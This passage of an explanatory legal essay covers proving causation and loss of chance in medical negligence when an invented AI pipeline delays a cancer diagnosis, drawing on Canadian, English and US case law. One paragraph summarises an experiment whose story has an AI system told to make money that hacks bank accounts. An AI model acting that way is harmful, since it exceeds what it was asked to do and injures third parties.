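# Proving who caused the harm when several AI systems were involved

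## What must be proved before anyone pays for a harm, and what do AI pipelines change?

Negligence is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. Most lawsuits over bad medical care in Canada, England and the United States are negligence claims. (Quebec has its own civil code, but a patient there must also prove a fault, an injury and a causal link between them.) The person who sues, the plaintiff, must prove four things.

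The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care, which is rarely disputed between doctor and patient. The defendant must also have been at fault, meaning they took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have. A radiologist who misses a shadow that most competent radiologists would also miss has made a mistake but is not at fault. The fault must have caused the harm, and the plaintiff must have suffered damage, meaning a real loss that a court can value in money.

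The plaintiff also carries the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court, and so loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The civil standard is the balance of probabilities, under which the court treats a fact as true if it is more likely than not. A plaintiff who shows a 51% probability that the fault caused the harm therefore recovers damages for the whole loss, but at 49% recovers nothing.

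Courts ordinarily decide causation with the but-for test, under which a fault caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) opens with the example of a patient who sues a drug company over a side effect. Nobody disputes that she took the drug or that she fell ill. The court must decide whether she would have fallen ill without the drug, a hypothetical that no witness could have seen.

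### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A patient had a chest scan, and a triage tool, which sorts scans by urgency, ranked it as low priority. A vendor had built the tool on another firm's general AI model, and the hospital had set the scores at which a scan moves up the queue. A radiologist signed the report. A third firm's AI assistant then summarised the report and failed to book the follow-up appointment. Doctors found the cancer nine months late, and the patient died. Of patients like this one, 42% survive with prompt treatment and 12% with late treatment. The court would value the loss at $1,000,000.

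This kind of arrangement is an AI pipeline, a chain of AI systems, firms and people in which each passes its output to the next before someone makes a decision. Five parties were involved in the hypothetical patient's care (the model firm, the vendor, the assistant's maker, the hospital and the radiologist), and the family has to prove its case against at least one of them.

### How likely is it that the delay caused the death?

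Suppose the family can prove everything except that the nine-month delay caused the death. Of 100 patients like this one, 58 die with prompt treatment and 88 die with late treatment, so the delay adds 30 deaths. The patient in this invented case was treated late and died, so they are one of the 88. The estimated chance that the delay caused the death is therefore 30 out of 88, or 34%. The chance that a fault caused a harm that has already happened is called the probability of causation. If R₁ is the risk of death with the fault and R₀ the risk without it, the formula is (R₁ − R₀) / R₁, here (0.88 − 0.58) / 0.88.

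Strictly, 34% is a minimum. The two survival rates show how many patients die under each treatment, but not which ones. A few patients might die of the prompt treatment itself, say on the operating table, yet live if doctors found the cancer late. For each such patient, the delay must have killed one more person, because the total deaths must still be 58 with prompt treatment and 88 with late treatment. There can be at most 12 such patients, since only 12 survive late treatment. The two extremes are as follows.

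| Of 100 patients like the one in the invented case | If delay never saves anyone | If delay saves as many as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 58 | 46 |
| Die only if doctors find the cancer late | 30 | 42 |
| Die only if doctors find it promptly | 0 | 12 |
| Survive either way | 12 | 0 |
| Probability of causation | 30/88 = 34% | 42/88 = 48% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that bounds of this kind are as tight as they can be without further assumptions. The lower bound is exact if late treatment never saves a patient whom prompt treatment would have killed, a condition they call monotonicity. In the invented case, the true probability is surely near the lower bound, because the upper bound requires that every patient who survived late treatment would have died if treated promptly, and nobody would believe that. Even the upper bound is under 50%,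 so the family loses. It also does not get 34% of the million, because Canadian courts refuse damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases.

A common shortcut reaches the same result by bad reasoning. It says that causation is more likely than not only when the fault at least doubled the risk. More than doubling the risk is enough if the comparison is fair, but it isn't necessary. In the litigation over benfluorex, a French diabetes drug also prescribed to suppress appetite, one study of over a million diabetic patients found 3.1 times the usual rate of hospital stays for heart-valve disease. The floor is then 1 − 1/3.1, or 68%, if the comparison was fair. When the risk less than doubles, the floor falls below 50%, but the true figure may still be above 50%. The statisticians Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) make this point in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*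 and credit it to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1989. The delay in the invented case multiplied the risk of death by only 1.5, but the claim fails because the ceiling is 48%, which is low because so many of these patients would have died anyway.

The outcome depends heavily on the survival figures. If late survival stays at 12% and prompt survival is above 56%, the lower bound exceeds one half and the family recovers $1,000,000. If prompt survival is below 44%, the upper bound is under one half and the family recovers nothing. Between 44% and 56%, the statistics cannot settle the matter. Expert witnesses will therefore dispute whether 42% is the right prompt-survival figure for a patient of this age with this tumour. They may also dispute whether the two groups behind the figures were otherwise alike. If patients whose cancer doctors found late were sicker for other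 reasons, the comparison overstates the harm from the delay. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and colleagues, 2021) notes that the bounds also carry ordinary sampling error, but describes them as the best inference available without further information or assumptions.

The formula can also leave out some people who were harmed, which favours the family a little. "Survival" in medical statistics means being alive after some fixed period. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) points out that the formula counts only people who would have escaped the harm altogether within that period, and leaves out those whose harm merely came sooner. In one of its examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench, and the gun is still the cause of his death. In another, 24 people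 exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, six more than would have done so without the exposure. If the radiation mutated the cells of six people and did nothing to the rest, it caused a quarter of the cases. The totals would look the same if it brought every case forward by five years, but then it would have played a part in all 24. So the delay in the invented case may have shortened the lives of some of the 58 who would have died anyway, and the 48% ceiling does not cover them. Their families could claim for the lost months, but they would need evidence about when the patient would otherwise have died, and the loss would presumably be worth much less than $1,000,000.

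### Which party failed, and did it matter?

The uncertainty discussed so far is whether a different decision would have saved the patient. Doctors and courts have dealt with it since long before AI. The family in the invented case also doesn't know which party failed or whether that failure changed the decision, and an AI pipeline makes these two uncertainties worse.

The general model may have been poor at reading this kind of scan. The vendor may have adapted it badly or tested it on the wrong patients. The hospital may have set the thresholds too high to keep the queue short. The radiologist may have signed in a hurry, and the assistant may have left out of the summary a line that would have prompted the booking. Several of these could be true at once. It is also possible that every system and person performed about as well as anyone could reasonably expect and the scan was still missed,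 in which case there was an error but nobody was at fault.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments on where people place the cause in such a chain. Fifty people read a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. In a version that split the AI into a language model and an agentic part, readers attributed more of the cause to the agentic part. By analogy, people hearing the invented case might blame the assistant that failed to book before they blamed the general model underneath the triage tool. The analogy is loose, since a bank theft involves a deliberate wrong and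 a missed scan usually doesn't. But legal judgments of causation lean on common sense, which seems to treat whichever component acted last and most independently as the cause, and that tells us little about where the fault lay.

If the family proves that the vendor was careless, it must still show that a careful vendor's tool would have led to prompt treatment. The radiologist might have read the scan the same way at the top of the queue, or the assistant might have lost the booking whatever the ranking. The right comparison is also open to question. It could be the same hospital with a better tool, or the same hospital with no tool, where the scan would have waited its turn. Dawid and colleagues observe that choosing the comparison can be as much a matter of policy as of science. For example, when governments sued tobacco companies over health costs, courts usually refused to hear the argument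 that smokers cost less because they die early.

This uncertainty can defeat a claim on its own. If we change the invented figures so that prompt treatment saves 90% of patients, the probability that the delay caused the death is at least 89%, enough to win easily if the delay were the only issue. But if there was only an even chance that a correct ranking would have led to prompt treatment, the probability that the bad ranking caused the death falls to between 44% and 50%. That is not more likely than not, so the vendor is not liable. Each of the other defendants can make the same argument by pointing to the failures before or after its own, although Canadian courts recognise some narrow exceptions for claims against several careless parties.

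### Opacity, secrecy and contracts

Hospital care involved many people before it involved software, but software can't testify about how it reached a decision. A lawyer can ask a radiologist under oath why she thought a shadow was harmless, but can't usefully ask a triage model the same question. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, argue that it is not always possible to tie the harmful output of such systems to something a legally responsible person did.

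Duffourc and Gerke cite a system trained to triage pneumonia patients, which researchers found had classed people with asthma as low risk. Asthmatics in the training records had done well, but only because hospitals had given them extra care. Anyone who knows this can ask whether the developer should have caught it. Without that explanation, a plaintiff can show that the ranking was wrong but can't tie the error to any particular person's conduct. Duffourc and Gerke expect the worst liability gaps where, among other things, the system worked as its maker designed it and the maker followed the safety regulations.

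The parties inside the pipeline often cannot see much more than the patient can. The American Medical Association gives the example of a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. Some of the missing information is in companies' test results and design documents, which they have commercial reasons to keep private. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote a report from a summit hosted by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, lists limited access to information about how the systems work among the obstacles for patients, along with proving that the AI caused the bad outcome (Health Tech World, *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, 2025).

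Cohen also expects the firms to blame one another and to have contracts that shift the cost among them afterward. An indemnity settles which firm ends up paying, which matters little to the patient so long as somebody pays. A licence that assigns tasks can do more damage to a claim, because a court may use it to decide what a firm had to be careful about. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* tells companies that such contracts may be useful defences, and suggests that they market their tools as an aid to medical judgment and never a replacement for it. In the invented case, the patient signed none of the contracts among the firms and the hospital, but those contracts could still decide whether the vendor had any duty beyond supplying working software.

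### The rulings so far

Hogan Lovells reports little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability when patients say an AI tool injured them. The medical ruling it names, which *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, November 2026) also mentions, concerns software that hardly counts as AI by current standards.

The Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, went to a clinic that ran a screening programme under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols. His heart ultrasound came back normal. According to one of the clinic's doctors, nobody interpreted the ultrasound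 film itself while Sampson was alive. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner gave him, in substance, a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The licence made HeartWise responsible for the software, the data entry and the return of the report, and left interpretation and diagnosis to the doctors. The court added that she had neither alleged nor offered any evidence that HeartWise mistyped the data or that its protocols were wrong. Her own cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old on it. Bettelheim says the developer escaped because the licence left final decisions to doctors. That is right but incomplete, since the court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had advertised the programme. For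 procedural reasons, the court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court. It did not have to decide what would happen if the software had been wrong and nobody could say why.

Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who sees American courts concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Courts may well be moving that way on AI in general, but *Sampson* is weak evidence that they are doing so in medicine. Newer medical suits are only beginning. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026).

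Meanwhile, the parties are bargaining over who should pay. The American Medical Association wants legislation to shield doctors who used an AI product as intended. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. He told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that when something goes wrong in the United States, "Right now it's the health system" that is responsible. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends about 95% of Canada's practising physicians, received 46 calls for advice about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. These calls were questions from doctors, not court judgments.

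## Why do Canadian courts refuse to pay for a lost chance of recovery?

Canadian judges have said little so far about medical AI, but since 1991 they have had a rule that covers patients whose doctors found a cancer late and who would probably have died anyway. In *Laferrière v. Lawson*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to allow medical claims for loss of chance, which are claims for a reduced chance of survival rather than for the death itself. The family in the invented case can show that the delay cut the patient's chance of survival from 42% to 12%, but it cannot prove that the delay caused the death.

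### The diagnosis in the file

In 1971 Ray Lawson, a Montreal surgeon, removed a lump from Mireille Fortier-Dupuis's right breast. The biopsy showed cancer, but Lawson discharged her after a routine follow-up and never told her about the cancer. She had no concerns until the autumn of 1974, and in April 1975 she learned that the diagnosis had been in her records for four years. By then the cancer had spread. She had more surgery and chemotherapy and died in January 1978. According to *Lessons from Laferriere v. Lawson*, by the Toronto malpractice lawyer Nijjar, she authorised her executor before her death to sue, and the claim was for $250,000.

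The trial judge found Lawson at fault for failing to tell her and to follow up. But the evidence from 1971 showed no "relevant" difference in survival between treated and untreated patients. According to the case summary *Laferriere v Lawson*, the judge accepted that earlier treatment would have improved her odds, but not that it would probably have prolonged her life, so he awarded no damages.

In 1988 the Quebec Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one and awarded $50,000. Justice Jacques reasoned that Fortier-Dupuis had certainly lost the opportunity to have the treatment she needed, and that the award should be proportionate to the treatment's likelihood of success, which was small. Justice Moisan agreed on the sum but meant it to cover her distress as well as the lost opportunity. Justice Vallerand dissented because he thought the theory replaced proof of a probability with proof of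 a mere possibility. He would have awarded $5,000 for her anguish at learning of the delay.

The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the award for the lost chance and gave the estate $17,500. Of this, $7,500 was for the better quality of life that earlier treatment might have brought the patient for a time, and $10,000 was for her psychological distress at knowing that doctors could have treated her sooner. The Court's docket for *Ray Ray Lawson v. Nicole Laferrière* lists one dissenter, Justice La Forest.

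### Why a disease is not a lottery

Justice Gonthier, writing for the majority, accepted that a lost chance could be worth money in exceptional cases. His clearest example was a lottery ticket that the seller carelessly fails to enter in the draw. No fact about the ticket would help a judge decide whether it would have won, so the buyer's loss can only be stated as odds. He thought cancer was different because, even if doctors might not fully understand its progress, treatment in 1971 would either have worked on this patient or not, and a court could look at evidence about which was more likely. On this view, the 42% in the invented case measures what doctors don't know about the patient, rather than a share of a recovery that the patient had and lost.

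Khoury (2014), in *Le juge canadien, anglais et australien devant l'incertitude causale*, gives a further reason. After studying French, Belgian and Quebec legal writing, Gonthier concluded that French courts needed the lost-chance doctrine because they demanded stricter proof of causation. Quebec law requires only proof on the balance of probabilities, which was already the more generous rule. Gonthier also objected that the doctrine would put doctors under "an exceptional regime of civil liability".

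The lottery comparison is the weak point. It works best when the court has evidence about the individual patient, such as a pathologist's finding that the tumour had already spread on the day of the missed diagnosis. In the invented case, the only evidence about what prompt treatment would have done is a survival rate, which leaves the judge in much the same position as the buyer of the ticket. Gonthier would presumably answer that a judge should look harder for evidence before resorting to odds. Under the principles he set out for doing so, which the legal-research company Alexi reproduces, statistics may be "indicative but not determinative", so a plaintiff whose statistics fall short of 50% can still win on other evidence. The year before, in *Snell v. Farrell*, the court had told judges to be "robust and pragmatic" about proof of causation.

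Another of the principles explains the $17,500. A plaintiff who can't prove that the fault caused the death may be able to prove that it caused a lesser harm, such as greater pain or a slightly shorter life. Khoury reports that later Quebec patients have benefited from this when experts could not say how the disease would have progressed with treatment. Nijjar thinks lawyers have neglected it and should claim for distress in every malpractice case. By her figures, the two awards come to about $32,000 in 2022 dollars. The invented patient's family could make a similar claim if the patient learned of the missed scan before dying, but they would recover a small fraction of the $1,000,000.

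### How the rule reached the rest of Canada

*Laferrière* applied Quebec's civil code. The other provinces use common law, which judges build up from earlier rulings, and for some years it was unclear whether the refusal to compensate for lost chances bound their courts. Justice McLachlin, who had sat on the case, suggested in a 1997 judgment that its principles might apply equally in other provinces, but wrote in a 1998 article that nobody had yet evaluated lost chances under the common law.

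The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected a claim for a lost chance of recovery in *Cottrelle v. Gerrard* (2003). The plaintiff, who had been diabetic for more than thirty years, lost her leg below the knee after a sore between her toes became infected and then gangrenous. The trial judge, according to an excerpt published by Alexi, found her family doctor negligent and called the negligence a "material cause" of the loss. On appeal, Justice Sharpe held that the evidence showed only that prompt care would have given her a chance of keeping the leg and, citing *Laferrière*, ruled that this was not enough.

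Some common lawyers were puzzled. Harold Luntz, an Australian scholar of injury law, asked on a mailing list why an Ontario court would treat two Quebec cases as settling the question, given what McLachlin had written in 1998. In *Fairchild considered*, the Canadian lawyer Cheifetz (2004) pointed to her 1997 remark as part of the answer and compared the rest to Lewis Carroll's riddle about the raven and the writing desk. Khoury notes that the common-law judges never mentioned how heavily the ruling relied on civil-law scholars. But she accepts that its main argument transfers well, since Quebec had borrowed the balance of probabilities from the common law.

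### Two English cases

The English courts had reached a similar result by less certain reasoning. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, a schoolboy fell from a tree and fractured his hip. The hospital missed the fracture until an X-ray five days later, and he developed a permanent disability. Even with a correct diagnosis, he would have had a 75% chance of the same disability, so the trial judge awarded him £11,500, a quarter of the full value.

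The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the award in 1987. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) explains the decision by noting that courts decide what happened in the past on the balance of probabilities and then treat the answer as certain. The fall had probably doomed the hip before the boy reached the hospital, so the law treated the hip as already doomed and found that the hospital's mistake had caused him no loss. Khoury notes that the judges avoided saying whether a lost chance could ever be compensated in a medical case.

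They had to answer the question in *Gregg v. Scott*, where the figures are close to those of the invented case. A doctor dismissed a lump under Mr. Gregg's arm as harmless, and another doctor diagnosed cancer nine months later. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The judges rejected his claim in January 2005 by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting in the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), thought it irrational that a patient who loses a 55% prospect of recovery gets full compensation while one who loses a 45% prospect gets nothing. He accepted the all-or-nothing approach for facts about the past, but not for what would have happened if a doctor had acted differently. He would have allowed compensation for a lost chance only to patients who were already ill or injured at the time of the fault, whose prospects were medically uncertain,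 and who lost a significant part of a reasonable chance. The patient in the invented case would meet all these conditions.

The majority had several worries. Lord Hoffmann thought only Parliament should make such a large change, given its consequences for insurers and the National Health Service. Baroness Hale pointed out that a plaintiff could recast almost any injury claim as a claim for a lost chance. If damages were also reduced in proportion to the probability in claims that now succeed, patients who prove their case at 70% would receive only 70% of their damages instead of the full amount. Lord Phillips feared the law would become incoherent if judges invented a special test of causation for each hard case.

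It mattered to Lord Phillips that Mr. Gregg was still alive at the time of the judgment. On Khoury's reading, he was prepared to allow damages for a lost chance once the feared harm had happened. If so, three of the five judges were open to awarding damages in a case like the invented one, where the patient has died. That would make English law less settled against the invented family than the result in *Gregg* suggests, although a hint from one judge in 2005 is weak support. Australia's High Court has since also refused damages for lost chances in medical cases, in *Tabet v. Gett* (2010).

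### Why a client can recover when a patient cannot

Canadian law does pay for some lost chances. Black's *Ghost of a chance* gives the example of a lawyer who misses the deadline for filing a client's lawsuit. If the lawsuit had a 30% chance of success, the client lost nothing on the balance of probabilities, because the case would probably have failed. Courts in the common-law provinces still award 30% of what a victory would have brought. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal accepted a claim against a lawyer on this basis in *Henderson v. Hagblom* in 2003, the same year an Ontario court rejected the diabetic patient's claim.

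Quebec does not make this distinction. In *Cansica Holding Inc. v. Boidman* (2018), lawyers admitted that they had sued too late to recover loans of $276,300. The trial judge found that a timely lawsuit would probably have brought in $67,247.67 from the sale of one mortgaged building, and awarded that sum plus $15,000 in legal fees. The client appealed for $812,779.77, arguing that it should also be compensated for its smaller chances of collecting from the debtors' other property. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Professional liability and the loss of chance in Quebec* (2019) describes how the Court of Appeal refused, relying on Gonthier's lottery ticket example. A lost lawsuit also differs from a lottery, because a judge can look at the debtors' assets and decide what a creditor would probably have recovered.

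The common-law provinces need a reason for compensating a client for a lost chance of winning a lawsuit but not a patient for a lost chance of recovery, and the judges in *Gregg* offered two. Lord Hoffmann distinguished chances that depend on a human decision, such as a judge's, from chances that depend on physical facts. Stevens (2005), in *Gregg v Scott*, replied with an old judicial remark that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Stevens preferred Baroness Hale's explanation that a lost chance of money is itself a loss of money, but a lost chance of avoiding an injury is not a physical injury. Her explanation is more convincing but awkward in cases of death, because much of what a family claims is the income that the dead person would have earned.

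### Weinrib's proposal and Acharya's reply

Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, has tried to show that courts could compensate patients for lost chances without disturbing the rest of the law. He agrees that nobody has a free-standing right to a chance. But he argues that a doctor who takes on a patient invites that patient to rely on careful treatment, and the purpose of the treatment is to give the patient whatever chance of recovery there is. A careless doctor violates the patient's right to careful treatment, and the lost chance measures the damage. Weinrib compares this to contract law, where an English court in 1911 compensated a woman whom the organiser of a beauty contest had wrongly kept out of one of its rounds, even though nobody could say whether she would have won.

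*No More Chances for Lost Chances* (Acharya, 2019) tests the proposal against Weinrib's own demand that law treat like cases alike. Suppose Plaintiff A proves a 70% likelihood that a doctor's negligence caused her injury, and Plaintiff B proves 30%. Under Weinrib's scheme, A recovers damages for the whole injury and B only for the lost chance. Acharya sees no reason for the difference, since both relied on a doctor, received careless treatment and can prove only a likelihood. Plaintiff C has the same 30% likelihood as B but gets nothing, because the careless party was a manufacturer. Plaintiff D's chance of survival falls from 30% to 10%, but she survives. Weinrib would not compensate her, even though she lost the better chance that he says she had a right to. In another example, a heart-attack patient's chance drops from 30% to 10%, and the family recovers damages if a doctor's carelessness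 caused the drop but not if a careless driver delayed the ambulance.

The comparison between A and B is a strong argument against any scheme that pays full damages above 50% and a percentage below it, but not against paying everyone a percentage. Acharya accepts that this would fix the mismatch, but objects that medical law would then compensate risks while the rest of negligence law compensates injuries. Plaintiff D is less of a problem than she suggests, since it is hard to say someone lost a chance when the outcome they hoped for happened. She also seems wrong to say that a specialist who misreads a chest X-ray and reports a harmless condition has not undertaken to improve anyone's chances, because people have chest X-rays so that somebody can treat what the X-ray shows.

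Weinrib's examples of C and the driver matter most for an AI pipeline because her argument depends on a relationship in which one person invites another to rely on them. In the invented case, the radiologist and the hospital had that kind of relationship with the patient, but the vendor, the model firm and the assistant's maker did not, and the patient may not have known that they existed. So a Canadian court that adopted Weinrib's theory could award the family damages if the radiologist was the careless party, but might have to refuse if it was the vendor, even though the lost chance would be the same 30 points.

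Many people will still object that a careless doctor escapes liability whenever the patient's odds were already poor. Lord Nicholls said that the doctor's duty to such patients becomes empty. The usual answer is that negligence law compensates people for harm and leaves punishment to others, such as the professional bodies that can suspend a doctor. A careless radiologist who gets lucky and harms nobody also pays nothing. But in the invented case nobody knows whether the radiologist harmed the patient, and courts would deny compensation to every patient with this cancer and these odds, however careless the hospital was. That must weaken the incentive to treat them carefully.

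### What each rule would pay

Courts in some other places do award damages for a lost chance. In Massachusetts the leading case is *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), about a man whose doctor failed for years to order the tests that would have found his stomach cancer. The jury decided that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first careless. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. The state's highest court upheld the award. Under its method, the chance of survival after the fault is subtracted from the chance before it, and the difference is multiplied by the full value of the loss. The court confined the doctrine to medical malpractice, partly because good survival statistics are more often available there than in other fields.

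Louisiana courts compensate a lost chance of recovery without using a formula. In the state's leading case, a routine chest X-ray showed a mass while Benjamin Smith was in hospital for a foot infection in 1987. The radiologist suspected lymphoma and recommended a further scan, but the hospital told neither Smith nor his family. According to LexPlug's *Smith v. State Dept. of Health & Hosp.*, the state's Supreme Court held in 1996 that a judge or jury should value the lost chance as a separate injury and award a lump sum based on all the evidence.

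French courts have routinely compensated lost chances (*perte de chance*) in medical liability cases since the 1960s. The award must be proportionate to the chance and can never equal the full value of the good outcome. This applies whether the lost chance was above or below 50%, so a patient who lost a 70% chance, and cannot prove more, receives 70%. That treats A and B equally, as Acharya demands, but A receives less.

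The table shows what each rule awards in the invented case, where the full loss is $1,000,000 and 12% of patients survive late treatment. The last column assumes instead that prompt treatment saves 62% of patients. The probability of causation is then at least 50/88, or 57%, so the family wins in Canada.

| Rule | Prompt treatment saves 42% | Prompt treatment saves 62% |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing (Canada) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
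| Lost chance only if the family cannot prove that the delay caused the death | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lost chance for everyone (France) | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Full value times the probability of causation (at its minimum) | $341,000 | $568,000 |

The last two rows differ because the 30-point drop in the chance of survival applies to the patient on the day of the missed scan, while the 34% applies to a patient who is known to have died. A rule that pays only after a death, and in proportion to the drop in the chance of survival, therefore pays each family slightly too little.

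Judges tend to overlook this difference. They usually ask only whether the patient had a better than even chance with proper treatment. If prompt treatment saved 53% of patients like the hypothetical one, most courts would find that this patient would probably have lived, and would award $1,000,000. Yet the minimum probability that the delay caused the death would be only 47% (41/88).

If Gonthier is right that each patient's outcome was already fixed, the all-or-nothing rule is better than its critics allow. Suppose the delay never saved anyone. Refusing to pay the families of all 88 patients who die after late treatment is then correct for 58 families and leaves the other 30 short by $1,000,000 each. Paying each family $300,000 under the lost-chance rule overpays 58 families by $300,000 and underpays the other 30 by $700,000. The average error is $341,000 under the all-or-nothing rule and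 $436,000 under the lost-chance rule. But every error under the all-or-nothing rule goes against the patients' families, so someone who thinks fairness means spreading the errors between patients and doctors will still prefer the lost-chance rule.

The Canadian rule also gives the parties more reason to fight over whether the chance of survival was above 50%. In Canada, expert evidence that raises the estimated chance of survival with prompt care from 48% to 52% can be worth the whole $1,000,000. Under the Massachusetts method, the same four points are worth $40,000 to a family that cannot prove causation.

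### Do a triage tool's error rates make the sum easier?

The judges in *Laferrière* had twenty-year-old survival statistics and expert opinions. Vendors of triage tools often measure how many cancers their tools miss, so the invented family could use those measurements to support part of its case. Suppose also that the vendor's tool wrongly gives low priority to 20 of every 100 scans that show cancer, and that a tool built with reasonable care would do so with 8. If the careful tool would catch everything the careless one caught, carelessness caused 12 of the 20 misses, or 60%. This is the same formula for the probability of causation, with missed scans in place of deaths.

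The family can now say that the vendor's carelessness probably caused the low ranking, which is more than most plaintiffs could say in 1991. It still can't say that the carelessness probably caused the death, because even if a correct ranking would certainly have led to prompt treatment, the probability is 60% of 34%, or about 20%. A court that paid for lost chances would have to decide how to treat the 60%. It could follow the approach that McGregor describes, round the 60% up to certainty and award $300,000, or it could multiply by 60% and award $180,000. Lord Nicholls would leave the 60% as a percentage, because whether a better tool would have flagged this scan is a question about what would have happened. But it is also a question about how a machine behaves, which looks more like Lord Hoffmann's physical facts.

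An error rate is also an average. In a 1999 case, Justice Gaudron of Australia's High Court doubted that statistics give any information about a particular patient's chance. A tool that misses 20% of cancers overall might miss 5% of large tumours and half of small ones, and the family would need the rate for a tumour like the patient's. The rate depends on the hospital as well as the vendor, because the hospital chose the threshold, and the same software would have missed a different number of cancers at a different one. The scans used to test the tool may also have come from healthier or younger patients than the hospital's.

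Unlike a tumour, however, software can be run again. If the hospital kept the scan and the vendor kept the version of the tool that ranked it, someone could run a better version on the same scan and see how it ranks it. That would be evidence about this patient, which is what Gonthier wanted judges to look for, and the court would not need an error rate for that step. The assistant that failed to book the appointment is more like his lottery ticket, because systems of that kind usually generate their words partly at random and may book the appointment on one run but not on the next.

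Even with better data on the tool's errors, the family would still have to rely on the survival rate, which comes from studies of cancer patients and doesn't depend on the hospital's software. In places like Massachusetts, a measured error rate can make a lost chance easier to value. It may also give courts there a reason to extend the doctrine from doctors to makers of medical software, since the courts justified the doctrine partly by the quality of the statistics. In Canada, the error rate would help the family prove why doctors saw the scan late, but the claim would fail at the same point as Fortier-Dupuis's.

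## What can a court do when the defendant's own fault left the evidence missing?

The family in the invented case has to argue from survival rates partly because nobody followed up the scan. A biopsy that month might have shown whether the cancer had already spread, so the carelessness that delayed the treatment may also have deprived the family of its best evidence. Since 1990, Canadian judges have been able to draw an adverse inference in this situation, which means finding a fact against a party because its own fault or silence left the evidence missing.

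### The eye operation

Margaret Snell was 70 when a surgeon, Dr. Farrell, removed a cataract from her right eye and implanted a lens. Bleeding started behind the eye, and the trial judge found that Farrell was careless not to stop the operation. The optic nerve later wasted away for lack of blood, and she lost the sight in that eye. The experts agreed that the bleeding could have caused this, but none would say for certain that it had. Farrell had also made the cause harder to prove, because continuing the operation made the bleeding impossible to detect, according to an Alberta judgment excerpted in Alexi's *Can a surgeon be negligent in continuing with an operation*.

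The trial judge awarded Snell $25,000, and Farrell appealed twice and lost both times. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), Justice Sopinka upheld the award but rejected a theory that some lawyers had taken from a Scottish case reported in 1973. Under that theory, a plaintiff need only show that the defendant created a risk and that the injury fell within it, and the defendant must then disprove causation. Sopinka kept the burden of proof on Snell but held that she didn't need scientific certainty to meet it.

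In Snell v Farrell (1990), Justice Sopinka of the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to be "robust and pragmatic" about the facts, since the law requires proof only that something is more likely than not, while medical experts tend to think in certainties. He also cited the English judge Lord Mansfield, who said in 1774 that courts should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce or to contradict. A surgeon usually knows more than the patient about what happened during an operation. If the patient offers some evidence that the surgeon's mistake caused the harm and the surgeon offers none in reply, the judge may conclude that it did.

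Lawyers sometimes say that this puts a "provisional or tactical burden" on the defendant. In a passage reproduced in Alexi's *The burden of proof is discretionary*, Sopinka warned that "this is not a true burden of proof". If the judge has heard all the evidence and still can't decide, a defendant who bore the true burden would lose, but under *Snell* the plaintiff loses, as in any other negligence case. A silent defendant risks only that a small amount of evidence will persuade the judge.

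### A spot on the lung

*Snell* left room to argue about whether a judge must sometimes draw the inference or is only allowed to. The case that settled this concerned Marc Émond, a non-smoker who seemed healthy when he had a chest X-ray at his annual check-up in November 2005. The radiologist saw a lesion and recommended another scan, and Émond had a second X-ray in January 2006 (Boctor, 2015, *When the Defendant's Fault Deprives the Plaintiff of Evidence of Causation*). His doctors did not suspect cancer until December 2006, when another X-ray showed that the lesion had grown. By then he had stage IV lung cancer, the most advanced stage. He died in June 2008, aged 47, and his partner, Cathie St-Germain, sued two of his doctors.

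The trial judge found the doctors careless for not investigating further after the first X-ray. The experts disagreed on causation. St-Germain's side said the cancer was still curable when the doctors should have ordered more tests, while the defence expert said Émond would have died when he did anyway. Early tests could have shown who was right, but the doctors hadn't ordered them. The judge acknowledged that she could draw an adverse inference for that reason, but she chose not to and preferred the defence expert's opinion.

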